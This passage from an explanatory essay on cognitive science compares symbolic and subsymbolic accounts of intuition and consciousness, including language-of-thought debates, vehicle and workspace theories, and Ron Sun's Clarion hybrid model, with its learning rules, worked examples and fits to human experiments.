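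The single step also helps with the second half of the dilemma. A symbolic program would find John, find Mary and put each in the other's place. The network never finds either of them, so it has no steps corresponding to the program's separate stages. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues more generally that a network implements a symbolic algorithm only if it carries out a more detailed version of the same algorithm. He thinks the most interesting networks don't do this. They may be able to take a structured thought apart and put it together again, but these are a tiny subset of the operations they can perform on it.

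Both sides need a further assumption about which representations the mind uses. A defender of symbols can reply that people are always systematic, while a network is systematic only if its patterns are suitably organised. But a programmer could also write a symbolic program with one unstructured symbol for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". The argument is decisive against networks with one unit per thought, but much weaker against the kind that Smolensky proposed.

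### A language of thought in fast thinking

Fodor's name for the mind's symbolic medium was the language of thought. It needn't resemble English, and animals might have one. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the case for it has grown stronger since Fodor set it out in 1975. They identify six properties that such a medium would tend to have:

- **Discrete constituents.** Its representations have separable parts. Someone can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, but in a picture of a pink square the same patch of the picture shows both the colour and the shape.
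- **Role-filler independence.** "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is the one loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- **Predicate–argument structure.** Applying "smokes" to "John" gives something that is true or false.
- **Logical operators.** There are symbols for *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*.
- **Inferential promiscuity.** Its representations are available for inference automatically, without the help of a natural language.
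- **Abstract content.** A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

A medium could lack some of these properties and still count. The theory predicts that they cluster, so finding two or three in a mental system makes the others more likely.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for the cluster in places that seem unlike language, such as perception, animal reasoning and fast automatic thinking. Fast thinking matters most for the format claim because it takes place outside working memory, so any logic in it is hard to explain as inner speech.

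One group of experiments uses arguments such as "All birds fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins fly", which is valid but has a false conclusion. Participants who only had to say whether the conclusion was believable could have ignored the argument, but they were slower and less confident when validity and believability conflicted. Participants remained sensitive to logical form while doing a second task, and even when told to respond at random.

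This could mean that people register logical form automatically, but the penguin example has a simpler explanation. Penguins and flying both appear in its premises, which could make "penguins fly" feel more familiar. In an invalid comparison such as "All birds have feathers; penguins are birds; therefore penguins fly", flying appears only in the conclusion. Such experiments support unconscious logic only to the extent that their valid and invalid arguments are matched in wording.

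Another line of evidence concerns implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure indirectly, for instance by how quickly people sort names together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Experiments by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham suggest that these attitudes can depend on inference, although many psychologists assumed they were associations built up by repetition. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Association alone should leave Ibbonif neutral, because his name appeared with one good word and one bad one, but participants' implicit attitudes depended on which shape they then saw. If they read a conditional sentence and saw no shape, they formed no attitude either way. In related work, one statement about what a group would appear with changed implicit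 attitudes more than 37 actual pairings did.

These results are a serious problem for the view that implicit attitudes are only associations, but they are weaker evidence that unconscious processes do logic. The participants read the sentences consciously and could have worked out consciously that Ibbonif was malicious. The sorting test may only show that automatic processes can use a conclusion that deliberate reasoning has already reached.

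Another finding fits this reading. Some participants saw a shape that the sentence hadn't mentioned, so no conclusion followed. Those who drew one anyway on a separate question also showed the mistake in their implicit attitudes, and those who avoided the mistake did not. Experiments that hide the premises from participants are a more direct test. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite one in which premises flashed too briefly to see seemed to trigger a simple inference.

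Their evidence from perception doesn't depend on verbal instructions. The visual system keeps object files, which track individual objects as they move and store some of their features. People can forget an object's colour and remember its orientation, or remember whether a book was open and forget its colour. If an object file were like a picture, these features should fade together. People also attach features to the wrong object, which suggests that each feature is stored separately. Some of these effects persist when participants repeat words aloud, which is meant to stop them from naming what they see.

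Block doubts that this evidence is about perception itself. He thinks seeing relies on picture-like representations and the language-like ones belong to visual working memory. If he is right, the evidence fits the subsymbolic–symbolic model quite well, since symbolic structure would appear when people hold something in mind. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that the same object files also underlie clearly visual effects, such as apparent motion.

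### Structured thoughts without symbolic processing

Chalmers accepts much of this evidence but disputes what it supports. He distinguishes the representational hypothesis, that thoughts are structured like sentences, from the computational hypothesis, that the symbols in that structure are also the smallest items on which mental processes operate. The first hypothesis could be true without the second in a typical neural network, because a pattern over many units carries the meaning while the computation takes place in the individual units.

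Chalmers's example is the way language models usually represent a sentence, as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word. The words remain separate, so the sentence has discrete constituents. But the individual numbers often have no clear meaning, and the model processes them by arithmetic. He concludes that the six properties support only the representational hypothesis, which he finds plausible.

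In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to the commentaries that combining representations is itself a form of computation. Evidence that people combine thoughts according to their structure is therefore evidence of computation over symbols, whether or not subsymbolic computation underlies it.

Smolensky could accept most of that. He denied that a symbolic description of intuition is exact, but not that it captures something real. Evidence that intuitive thought departs from its supposed rules in a graded way would favor his view over a thoroughly symbolic one.

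In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan (2023) describes an experiment in which he and Lilia Rissman had people sort scenes, without words, by who was acting and who was being acted on. People had to discover this rule themselves, and about 40% failed to do so in the time available. Those who discovered it applied it more readily to scenes that resembled their training examples or contained a typical agent. If people had a single symbol for "agent" that applied to anything in that role, they should have applied the rule equally readily to all agents.

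Lupyan also points out that children under about five have great trouble learning categories defined by even the simplest logical rules. Adults struggle with the rule "one or the other but not both", and they do better with simple rules when the features involved are easy to name. These findings are easier to explain if people follow rules slowly and deliberately, with the help of language, than if logical symbols underlie most thinking, so Lupyan's evidence mostly favours the model's format claim. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that mistakes in reasoning come from how the mind stores and uses beliefs, not from the format of those beliefs.

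Graded behaviour isn't conclusive either. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought alone*, argue that symbols have to connect to the world through imprecise recognition procedures. Someone might have a discrete symbol for cats and still hesitate over a cat with the brain of a skunk. On this view, the graded processes around a symbolic system would usually blur its effects on behaviour. This makes it harder to rule out symbols with evidence like Lupyan's, and also harder to detect them.

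Tests on infants and animals can help show whether logical symbols exist without language. In one task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. Many animals then choose the other cup. They may be reasoning "A or B; not A; so B", or they may be treating each cup as a separate possibility and dropping the empty one. A harder version uses two pairs of cups, with a reward hidden in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair only might. Two-and-a-half-year-olds fail this version, some three-year-olds pass it, and an African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial.

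The psychologist Susan Carey still finds no good evidence that animals or children without language make this inference (*Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, 2023). Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute the children's failures to the demands of the task. They cite a version that requires less memory, in which three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time. But these children can already talk, so their success doesn't show whether they could make the inference before they learned language.

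The philosophers Attah and Machery object to the method of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who accept that minds also use pictures, maps, associations and perhaps network-like representations. Those formats might account for the same data. In a commentary published with the article by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, the philosopher David Pereplyotchik asks what finding would refute the claim that the six properties cluster. Musical thought might have only half of them, and he doubts that this would count as a refutation.

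Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have a good answer about particular cases. If the features in object files had faded together, there would have been no support for a symbolic account of them. They have less to say about the general hypothesis, and they admit that they don't know whether the six properties define a language of thought or are only signs of one. They conclude only that many of the mind's formats are languages of thought.

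That casts doubt on a simple version of the format claim, in which unconscious thinking consists of associations between similar things, but not on Smolensky's version, because a network can have structured patterns.

### Network activity as consciousness itself

The philosophers O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, start from networks, as Smolensky did, but reach a very different view of the unconscious. They divide theories of consciousness into process theories and vehicle theories. According to process theories, a mental representation becomes conscious because of what happens to it, for instance because some central system selects it. According to vehicle theories, it is conscious because of the kind of physical thing it is. A "vehicle" is whatever carries a content, as ink carries the content of a printed sentence.

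O'Brien and Opie propose a vehicle theory in which phenomenal experience is the explicit representation of information in the brain's networks. A piece of information is explicit if a physically separate object represents it, and non-explicit if it exists only as a disposition to produce something. In a network, a stable pattern of activity is explicit and the knowledge in the connection weights is not. This is how their theory accounts for the brain storing far more than anyone experiences at one time. On their theory, the unconscious consists of the weights and the brief, unsettled activity that leads from one stable pattern to the next.

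They argue that symbolic theories can't support a vehicle theory. A symbolic mind would hold many explicit symbols that nobody experiences, such as stored beliefs and the intermediate steps of unconscious inferences, so explicitness alone couldn't make a symbol conscious.

Smolensky had also connected consciousness with stable patterns, but he treated stability as necessary and not sufficient. O'Brien and Opie treat it as sufficient too. On their account, when "10 cents" comes to mind, a network whose weights store what the person knows about sums of money has settled into a stable pattern, and that pattern is the conscious thought. The person does not first consider "10 cents" unconsciously and then become aware of it. If the network settled on an intermediate result along the way, the person would experience that too, however briefly. Checking the answer is a series of stable patterns,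 so it is conscious as well. O'Brien and Opie can therefore accept that intuitions are produced subsymbolically and by unconscious steps, provided none of those steps is stable, but they do not need inspection to be symbolic.

The main evidence against them comes from experiments in which people seem to represent something explicitly without experiencing it. In some, participants heard different speech in each ear and attended to only one. James Lackner and Merrill Garrett (1972) played ambiguous sentences to the attended ear and words that favoured one meaning to the other. None of the participants could report anything systematic about those words, but their paraphrases leaned towards the favoured meaning, so their brains had apparently understood speech they never experienced.

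O'Brien and Opie cite several criticisms of this conclusion. Participants described their experience only afterwards, when they may have forgotten hearing the crucial words, and recognition tests can reveal things that people fail to recall. Nobody measured where their attention went, and the effect didn't appear in later experiments that controlled attention better. Richard Corteen, who had helped to develop the method, later wrote that he had never been sure his participants weren't momentarily aware of the crucial words.

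The criticism of those experiments is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If forgetting can explain every case in which people deny an experience, no denial can count as evidence against O'Brien and Opie's theory. Phillips found the same difficulty in experiments on phenomenal consciousness generally. O'Brien and Opie's definition also has a gap. A pattern that lasts a tenth of a second is stable for a process that reads it every hundredth of a second and fleeting for one that reads it every second. If stability depends on what other parts of the brain do with a pattern, then the theory is partly a process theory after all.

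### Better representations and learned self-description

Another theory that builds everything from networks treats consciousness as a matter of degree. In *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, Axel Cleeremans (2014) argues that conscious and unconscious thinking depend on the same computational principles. They differ partly in the quality of their representations, meaning how strong, stable and distinct the patterns of activity are.

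A made-up example shows how one mechanism could look like two. Suppose a person must choose between two answers, each represented by a unit with an activation between 0 and 1. The person picks the answer whose unit is more active, but can report a reason only if that activation exceeds 0.7. With activations of 0.4 and 0.3, the person chooses the first answer and says it was a guess. With 0.9 and 0.3, they choose the same answer and can explain it. An experimenter might conclude that an unconscious system made the first choice and a conscious system the second, though the same two units produced both.

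In *An Evaluation of Dual-Process Theories of Reasoning*, Magda Osman (2004) reviewed tasks that psychologists had taken as evidence for two systems of reasoning, and argued that a single system could produce all the results if its representations varied in quality. In her account, weak representations give rise to implicit reasoning, which people can neither report nor control. Stronger ones support explicit reasoning. Very strong ones, built up by long practice, support automatic reasoning, in which people are aware of what they think but find it hard to stop, as when most adults see a familiar word and can't help reading it.

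This framework challenges the idea that production and inspection differ in kind. Osman can accept that "10 cents" comes first and that a check sometimes corrects it, but would attribute both to one system. The framework can also explain how an intuitive answer can be fully conscious and still hard to resist, which the model has trouble explaining.

Evans and Stanovich accept that people vary continuously in how carefully and willingly they deliberate, but deny that this puts deliberation and intuition on a single scale. Their main evidence is that burdening working memory increases particular intuitive errors. A single-system theorist could reply that the burden weakens the newer, more fragile representations and leaves the habitual answer untouched. But a theorist with enough freedom to decide which representations are strong could explain almost any pattern of errors this way. The single-system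 theory needs a measure of the quality of representations that doesn't depend on the answers it is meant to predict.

Cleeremans doesn't think strong, stable patterns are enough for consciousness, because a network can have them without containing any information about having them. He proposes that the brain also learns, unconsciously, to redescribe its own activity, and that a person is conscious because of these descriptions. He and his colleagues illustrated the idea with pairs of networks. One network learned a task, while the other received the first one's activity as input and learned to bet on whether the first was right. High bets on correct answers show that information about the quality of the first network's state is available to the second.

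Betting of this kind is a sort of inspection that uses no symbols. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, it might correspond to a feeling that "10 cents" came too easily, which could make someone reconsider the answer before they have any rule for checking it. Whether betting networks illustrate consciousness is much less clear, because an engineer could build a similar confidence estimate into a spam filter without anyone supposing that the filter was conscious.

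### Conscious materials and automatic steps

"An unconscious intuition" can mean that a person is unaware of the processing steps, or unaware of the information those steps work on. Shea and Frith introduced their "Type Zero" category to distinguish the two. Type Zero cognition is automatic processing of inputs that aren't conscious, Type 1 is automatic processing of conscious inputs, and Type 2 is deliberate processing of conscious inputs.

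A person walking over rough ground constantly adjusts their balance in response to signals from the inner ear and the soles of the feet. They notice few of these signals and adjust automatically, so this is a plausible case of Type Zero cognition. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, by contrast, the solver consciously reads "$1.10" and "$1.00", and "10 cents" then comes to mind. The materials and the result are both conscious, and only the step between them is unconscious. Intuition in this sense constantly takes in conscious thoughts, so it isn't sealed off from consciousness.

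Shea and Frith think conscious inputs affect even automatic processing. Conscious information can be combined with information from very different sources, while Type Zero processes, whose inputs are unconscious, tend to be specialised. Someone interviewing a job candidate might form an immediate impression that combines a reference letter, a hesitation in the candidate's voice and a colleague's remark from last week. The interviewer couldn't say how these combined, but would probably have to be aware of each, at least briefly, for all three to affect the impression.

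Their proposal narrows the awareness claim. It is still plausible that people have no access to the steps that produce candidate thoughts, but false that production takes place wholly outside consciousness. Defenders of the model should also expect the quality of intuitions to depend on what a person was conscious of beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the unconscious being an independent source of ideas.

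Their categories don't specify whether processing is symbolic or subsymbolic. Automatic processing of conscious inputs could be a network settling into a stable state or the unconscious application of a rule. The categories also depend on the contested empirical claim that unconscious information has a limited ability to combine across domains. If experiments showed that it could combine as freely as conscious information, the distinction between Type Zero and Type 1 would still exist but would matter much less.

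### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, is a process theory of consciousness. O'Brien and Opie describe it as their main example of the approach they reject. According to Baars, the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a global workspace, a kind of central exchange. Only a few can get a message into it at a time, because messages might contradict each other, and processors sometimes work together to keep others out. A message's content is conscious when the message enters the workspace and goes out to processors throughout the brain.

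The theory would apply to the puzzle roughly as follows. Some processors read the words, others split $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents, and others estimate how much a ball should cost. Several of them converge on "10 cents", so it wins the competition and becomes conscious. Processors that took no part in producing the answer then receive it. One of them may add 10 cents to $1.10 and get $1.20, and if that result wins the next competition, the person notices that something is wrong.

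This gives a mechanism for the order claim, because competition comes before broadcast, and broadcast lets the rest of the mind react to a candidate thought. It only partly supports the control claim, since the processors that could detect the mistake may lose the competition or never respond. It also changes the claim that inspection is conscious, because the addition takes place inside an unconscious processor and only its result reaches the workspace. A person who checks an answer line by line is then conscious of a series of results, each of which arrived in the same way as "10 cents" did.

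Baars's theory doesn't require the broadcast content to be symbolic. O'Brien and Opie complain that in it the nature of the representational vehicles is secondary and only access to the workspace matters. One could argue that symbols are needed anyway, because many different processors have to use the same message. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make a similar argument about perception and thought. They suggest that systems that feed each other information should share a format, and that languages of thought could serve as a common code. If so, symbols would be well suited to the workspace, and the model's pairing of consciousness with symbols would follow from the function Baars gives consciousness, which is to share information among processors.

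Pereplyotchik's reply to the argument about perception applies here too. Neural networks often learn to map one format onto another that shares no structure with it, such as names onto faces or letters onto speech sounds. Each processor could likewise learn to interpret the same pattern of activity in its own way. People are also conscious of things that no symbol captures well, such as the exact shade of a wall or the taste of a particular coffee. A workspace that could broadcast only symbols would leave these out. The theory is therefore compatible with the format claim but gives no reason to believe it.

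The table below compares the theories with the four claims. "Open" means that a theory could be true whether or not the claim is.

| Theory | Order claim | Format claim | Awareness claim | Control claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language of thought** | Open | Rejects it for much of production | Accepts that much production is unconscious | Open |
| **Consciousness as stable network activity** | Open | Accepts that production is subsymbolic; inspection need not be symbolic | Accepts it only for unsettled activity and stored weights | Open |
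| **One graded system** | Open | Rejects a difference in kind | Accepts it as a matter of degree | Accepts it for representations of suitable quality |
| **Type Zero, Type 1 and Type 2** | Open | Open | Accepts it for the steps of an intuition, but not always for its inputs | Open |
| **Global workspace** | Accepts that competition precedes broadcast | Open | Accepts it for production; inspection is conscious only in its results | Allows correction without guaranteeing it |

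## Computer simulations of people with the Clarion model

The theories compared above exist mainly as prose, which leaves their predictions open to interpretation. Since the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun has been developing Clarion (Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line), a program that implements the subsymbolic–symbolic division. The program produces specific answers and mistakes, so researchers can compare it with people in each experimental condition.

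Clarion is a hybrid of the kind Smolensky rejected as "cohabitation". Its lower level uses neural networks for implicit knowledge, which people have trouble putting into words, and its upper level uses explicit rules, which they can state.

### The two levels

In the part of Clarion that chooses actions, the lower-level network receives the situation as a list of features, such as (colour, white), and gives each possible action a score. The upper level groups features into "chunks". Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, give the example of a chunk for a table that is large and white and has four legs. A single upper-level unit stands for the chunk, and its links to the feature units in the lower level let the two levels communicate. Rules connect chunks to actions.

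In *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, Slusarz and Sun (2001) identify Clarion's lower level with implicit knowledge because individual units inside a trained network generally have no meaning, and the upper level with explicit knowledge because each unit there stands for a clear concept. Clarion therefore makes a single assumption about the format of knowledge and whether people are aware of it. They add that knowledge spread over many units isn't completely inaccessible, but reaching it takes indirect steps.

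This version of the format claim is looser than Smolensky's. "White" and the actions the network chooses between are ordinary concepts, so only the units in the middle of the network are subsymbolic in his sense. The upper level also consists of units, but they have labels.

### How each level learns

The lower level learns by trial and error, usually with a method called Q-learning. The network's score for an action is an estimate of how much reward will follow, and the error in that estimate is

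error = reward + γ × (best score available in the next situation) − current score.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Counting these rewards gives credit to an action that earns nothing itself but leads to them. If feedback is immediate, the middle term drops out. An action with a score of 0.5 that earns a reward of 1 then has an error of 0.5. The network changes its weights slightly to reduce the error, and it usually needs many such changes.

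The upper level can acquire a rule in one step. Someone can state the rule, or Clarion can guess one and keep it if it works. Clarion can also extract a rule from the lower level. When the lower level's network chooses an action that turns out well enough, and no existing rule covers the case, Clarion adds a rule of the form "in this situation, take this action". It then counts the rule's successes and failures.

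Wilson and colleagues illustrate extraction with a task in which a mark keeps appearing in one of four positions and people learn to anticipate it. Suppose the positions repeat in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The first extracted rule might be "after 1 2 3 2 3, expect 4". Clarion then tries to simplify it by comparing ratings of the form

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

In an example with made-up counts, a rule with three successes and no failures has a rating of 4/5 = 0.80. A version that ignores the first position makes the same predictions in this sequence, so its record is no worse and Clarion can adopt it. A version that keeps only the last two positions, "after 2 3, expect 4", is wrong half the time, because 2 follows "2 3" as often as 4 does. With five successes and five failures, it has a rating of 6/12 = 0.50. The program compares ratings by the logarithm of their ratio,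 here log₂(0.50/0.80) ≈ −0.68, and a negative result means the simplification loses accuracy. If a rule starts to fail, Clarion narrows its condition, and it deletes the rule when nothing is left of the condition.

In Smolensky's account, a novice starts with rules, and practice turns them into intuition. Clarion can learn in that direction too, but Sun emphasizes the opposite one, where people acquire a skill and then work out rules that describe it. Slusarz and Sun complain that earlier models of the mind had almost entirely left out this possibility.

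### Combining the two outputs

Slusarz and Sun combine the levels with a weighted sum:

final score = 0.2 × (rule's recommendation, 0 or 1) + 0.8 × (network's score).

Suppose the network scores action A at 0.50 and action B at 0.60. The network has a weight of 0.8 and the rules have a weight of 0.2, so with no rules, A totals 0.40 and B totals 0.48. A rule that recommends A adds 0.2 to its total, which becomes 0.60 and exceeds B's even though the network has four times the weight. The program then chooses at random, with probabilities that strongly favour the action with the higher total.

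Clarion allows other arrangements. It can pick one level at random, with probability proportional to each level's past success. A negative conclusion in the upper level can veto an action that the lower level favours. The lower level can also send its result up for correction, which Wilson and colleagues think is likely in reasoning. The upper level can also send its result down as guidance, which they think is most likely in skilled performance. Only sending results up for correction fits the subsymbolic–symbolic model defined at the start, so Clarion as a whole is compatible with both the order claim and its denial.

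Slusarz and Sun tested the weighted sum on an experiment by Stanley and colleagues (1989). Participants ran a simulated sugar factory, choosing the size of its workforce on a 12-level scale to keep production at a target. Unknown to them, production equalled twice the workforce level minus the previous production level, plus some noise. A second version used the same formula, but participants chose how friendly to be in order to keep a simulated person "very friendly". Some participants had to explain their thinking after every ten trials. Others saw 12 correct examples in advance or learned a rule of thumb, which was to choose the level halfway between current production and the target.

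| Group | Factory: people | Factory: Clarion | Person: people | Person: Clarion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Explained their thinking | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Saw examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Learned the rule of thumb | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

The scores are average numbers of on-target responses in each block of ten. Clarion reproduces the benefit of every kind of help, but it did worse with the rule of thumb than with examples when controlling the simulated person, whereas people did better. The researchers adjusted Clarion for each group. They built the examples and the rule of thumb into its upper level, and for the group that explained its thinking they changed a threshold so that Clarion would try out more rules. The result supports the idea that explicit rules can improve a partly implicit skill, but the researchers chose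 to represent explaining one's thinking as more activity among the rules.

In a related experiment by Berry and Broadbent (1988), the simulated person's mood depended either on the participant's latest response or on the one before it. Instructions to search for the pattern improved participants' performance in the first case but impaired it in the second, where the pattern was harder to spot. Deliberate thinking can therefore make performance worse, which is consistent with the control claim but easy to miss when the process is called "inspection".

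### Creative problem solving

Sébastien Hélie and Sun (2010), in *Incubation, Insight, and Creative Problem Solving*, used Clarion to explain how people solve problems that have no obvious procedure. Their explicit-implicit interaction theory has five principles:

1. Explicit and implicit processing are different. Explicit processing follows fairly exact rules and is available to consciousness. Implicit processing is associative and isn't available to consciousness.
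2. The same knowledge often exists in both forms. A tennis player may know instructions for a serve and also have the skill of serving.
3. Both kinds of processing work on most tasks at the same time, and they can reach conflicting conclusions.
4. The mind integrates their results, so tasks differ only in how explicit they are.
5. Processing often repeats. If the integrated result isn't definite enough and time remains, another round may begin.

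The algorithm turns these principles into a cycle. A problem enters both levels. The upper level applies its rules, which gives each candidate answer some explicit support, while the lower-level network settles into a pattern that gives each candidate some implicit support. The program then integrates the two by taking the larger:

support = max(explicit support, λ × implicit support).

The number λ sets how much the task relies on implicit processing. Next, the program chooses a candidate at random, giving candidate *i* the probability

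P(*i*) = e^(support of *i* / α) / (sum of the same expression over all candidates).

The number α controls noise. A low α exaggerates differences in support, so the program nearly always picks the candidate with the most support, while a high α makes all candidates almost equally likely to be picked. The highest of these probabilities is the program's confidence. If it reaches a threshold, ψ, the program gives the chosen answer. Otherwise, the program doesn't report the answer but uses it as the input for the next cycle.

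In an example of the process with invented numbers, the problem is to find a word that goes with "sense", "courtesy" and "place", and the solution is "common". Let λ = 1, α = 0.2 and ψ = 0.8.

| | Explicit support | Implicit support | Larger | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1: "good" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Cycle 1: "common" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Cycle 2: "good" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
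| Cycle 2: "common" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

In the first cycle, confidence is 0.62, so nothing surfaces. Suppose the random choice falls on "common", the less likely word. It goes back into both levels, where it fits all the cues, and its support rises. Confidence rises to 0.95 and "common" surfaces. With α = 1, confidence in the second cycle would have reached only 0.65, and the program would have continued. Noise therefore helps the program find unusual candidates but makes it slower to commit to any of them.

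The theory uses this cycle to explain the psychologist Graham Wallas's four stages of creative work. Preparation is mostly explicit, since a person has to understand instructions and set goals. During incubation, after the person gives up for the moment, implicit cycles continue below the threshold. Insight comes when confidence crosses the threshold, and a sudden large jump in confidence accounts for a strong "aha" feeling. Verification is explicit again, and if the answer fails, the person returns to an earlier stage.

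The order claim therefore holds between insight and verification, but within each cycle the two levels work side by side. The control claim is also limited, because the model takes the larger of the two levels' support for each candidate. An explicit rule can't reduce the support a candidate gets from the lower level. It can only support a rival more strongly or influence a later cycle, so the model can't reject a candidate outright until verification.

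### Four experiments

Hélie and Sun simulated four published experiments and judged the simulations mainly by whether the simulated participants showed the same differences between conditions as the real ones.

Yaniv and Meyer (1987) gave people definitions of rare words and asked for the words. People who couldn't find a word rated how strongly they felt they knew it. They then saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a real word. They recognized the word they had failed to find faster than unrelated words, especially after a strong feeling of knowing. In the Clarion simulation, the definition activates the missing word, but confidence, which represents the feeling of knowing, stays below the threshold for answering. The leftover activation speeds up the later decision. The simulation reproduced the pattern, but so would any memory network in which activation spreads and fades,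 and Yaniv and Meyer had already explained their result by spreading activation.

Smith and Vela (1991) had people study drawings and recall as many as they could, then take a second test after a break of up to ten minutes. The longer the break, the more drawings people recalled only on the second test. The simulated participants showed the same increase, because implicit processing continued through the break and each extra cycle gave missed items another chance to be recalled. Unconscious processing may explain the result in people too, but according to the review *Creativity*, researchers haven't established that it is the reason breaks help.

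Durso and colleagues (1994) gave participants a riddle in which a man walks into a bar and asks for a glass of water, the bartender points a shotgun at him, and the man says "thank you" and leaves. The explanation is that he had hiccups and the fright cured them. Participants judged how closely concepts in the story were related, and those who had solved the riddle connected the concepts differently from those who hadn't. In the simulation, the solution depends on an unlikely connection, and the program found it more often as α increased. This fits the idea that insight comes from considering unlikely explanations, but it isn't much of a quantitative test because nobody measured how noisy the participants' thinking was.

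Schooler and colleagues (1993) found that people who had to talk through their reasoning solved fewer insight problems but just as many analytic problems. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Hélie and Sun represented talking as a shift towards explicit processing, which takes away the implicit support that insight problems need but makes little difference to problems the program can solve by rules. The simulation showed the same contrast. An earlier version of the model, in *Knowledge integration in creative problem solving*, had also reproduced overshadowing.

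The overshadowing result is probably the most interesting of the four when compared with the sugar factory result. Talking helped people run the factory but hindered them on insight problems, and Clarion explains both effects by a greater role for rules. The extra rules help if people can find a useful rule for the task, and otherwise they interfere. A theory that explains opposite effects with one mechanism deserves more credit than one that explains each separately, but Clarion needs an independent way to predict which tasks have a useful rule that people can find.

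### Sun's disagreement with popular dual-process accounts

In *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models*, Sun calls some claims about fast intuition and slow reasoning "somewhat simplistic", citing Kahneman's and Evans's versions as examples.

He accepts that implicit processing is generally faster for knowing how to do something, such as returning a tennis serve. He denies that it is generally faster for knowing facts, and cites the simulations of problem solving. Implicit processing of a riddle may take many cycles, enough time to apply several explicit rules. Speed is therefore a poor guide to which process produced an answer. He also thinks people have some conscious control over intuition, so it may not be entirely automatic.

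Sun also disputes the claim that the two processes run in a fixed order. He argues that explicit thinking can be active from the start and constantly present, whereas in default-interventionist theories it steps in only occasionally. The bat-and-ball puzzle only partly fits his view. People consciously read the question before "10 cents" comes to mind, but many then seem to accept that answer without checking it. Sun's argument gives better reason to avoid assuming a fixed order than to conclude that both processes always work on the same question together.

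His evidence that intuition can be slow is also partly circular, because it rests largely on simulations that assume implicit processing continues over many cycles. The simulations show that slow intuition is coherent and could explain the data. Establishing that people have it requires experiments that rule out simpler explanations of why taking a break helps.

### What a good fit shows

When Hélie and Sun published their theory, Sun said in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *New Psychology Theory Enables Computers To Mimic Human Creativity* that it explained "how we solve problems creatively". The simulations' fit to human data supports that claim less strongly than it seems to.

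A later study shows how flexible the model is. Calic and Hélie (2018), in *Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps?*, simulated experiments in which people solved more word puzzles like "sense, courtesy, place" after reading or writing about a paradox. For people without this preparation, they set α to 550 and ψ to 0.45. For people with it, they added 450 to α and subtracted 0.20 from ψ. In the first experiment, the simulated people without the paradox solved 3.87 puzzles on average and the real ones 3.88. The reported R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.997 for this experiment and 1.000 for another. The perfect score came from only two averages, though. If R² is a squared correlation, as it appears to be, any two averages that differ give a perfect score, because a straight line passes through any two points.

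Another of their simulations is more persuasive. It modeled an experiment with four conditions, which encouraged people to search more widely, to tolerate unfamiliar ideas more readily, both, or neither. Calic and Hélie kept the values they had already chosen and applied the changes to α and ψ separately.

| Condition | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Wider search only | 3.0 | 2.9 |
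| More tolerance only | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Both | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The simulation captured the finding that wider search helps only when tolerance also increases, though it underestimated the combined effect. Simulated people with an unusually high threshold and ordinary noise solved about 15% fewer puzzles after the paradox, because they generated more alternatives but did not become confident in any of them. An experiment on people with that style of thinking could show this prediction to be false, so it would test the theory much better than another fit to known results.

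Even a successful prediction wouldn't establish that there are two levels. The equations for choice and confidence need only a list of candidates with a number for each, which a single network could supply. The two parameters that accounted for the results in this study, α and ψ, both apply after the levels have merged. The argument for a separate upper level is stronger in the factory experiment, because people improved as soon as they heard a rule of thumb, and it isn't obvious how a network that learns by small adjustments could do that. But Smolensky's single network could store a spoken rule quickly and interpret it later, so this evidence counts only against simpler networks.

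Researchers have also applied ACT-R, a rival program, to the task with the repeating sequence of positions. ACT-R divides the mind into knowledge of facts and knowledge of procedures, but doesn't clearly separate implicit from explicit processing. A fair comparison would give each program the same number of adjustable settings, fix those settings on one set of conditions, and test which program better predicts results in new conditions. A simple first step would be to remove Clarion's upper level and refit the rest.

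The lower level could also have the opposite problem of being too simple. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* argues that the unconscious restructuring behind insight includes an analytic, goal-oriented search. If so, unconscious thought does some of what Clarion reserves for explicit rules, and the division between subsymbolic and symbolic processing doesn't match the division between unconscious and conscious thought.

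### Does Clarion explain awareness?

Clarion partly explains access. A rule in the upper level is a separate item, so the program can retrieve it, combine it with other rules, test it and delete it. Knowledge in the lower level affects behaviour only through the output of the whole network. This difference would make upper-level knowledge easier to use in reasoning and to report, if a language system could read that level directly.

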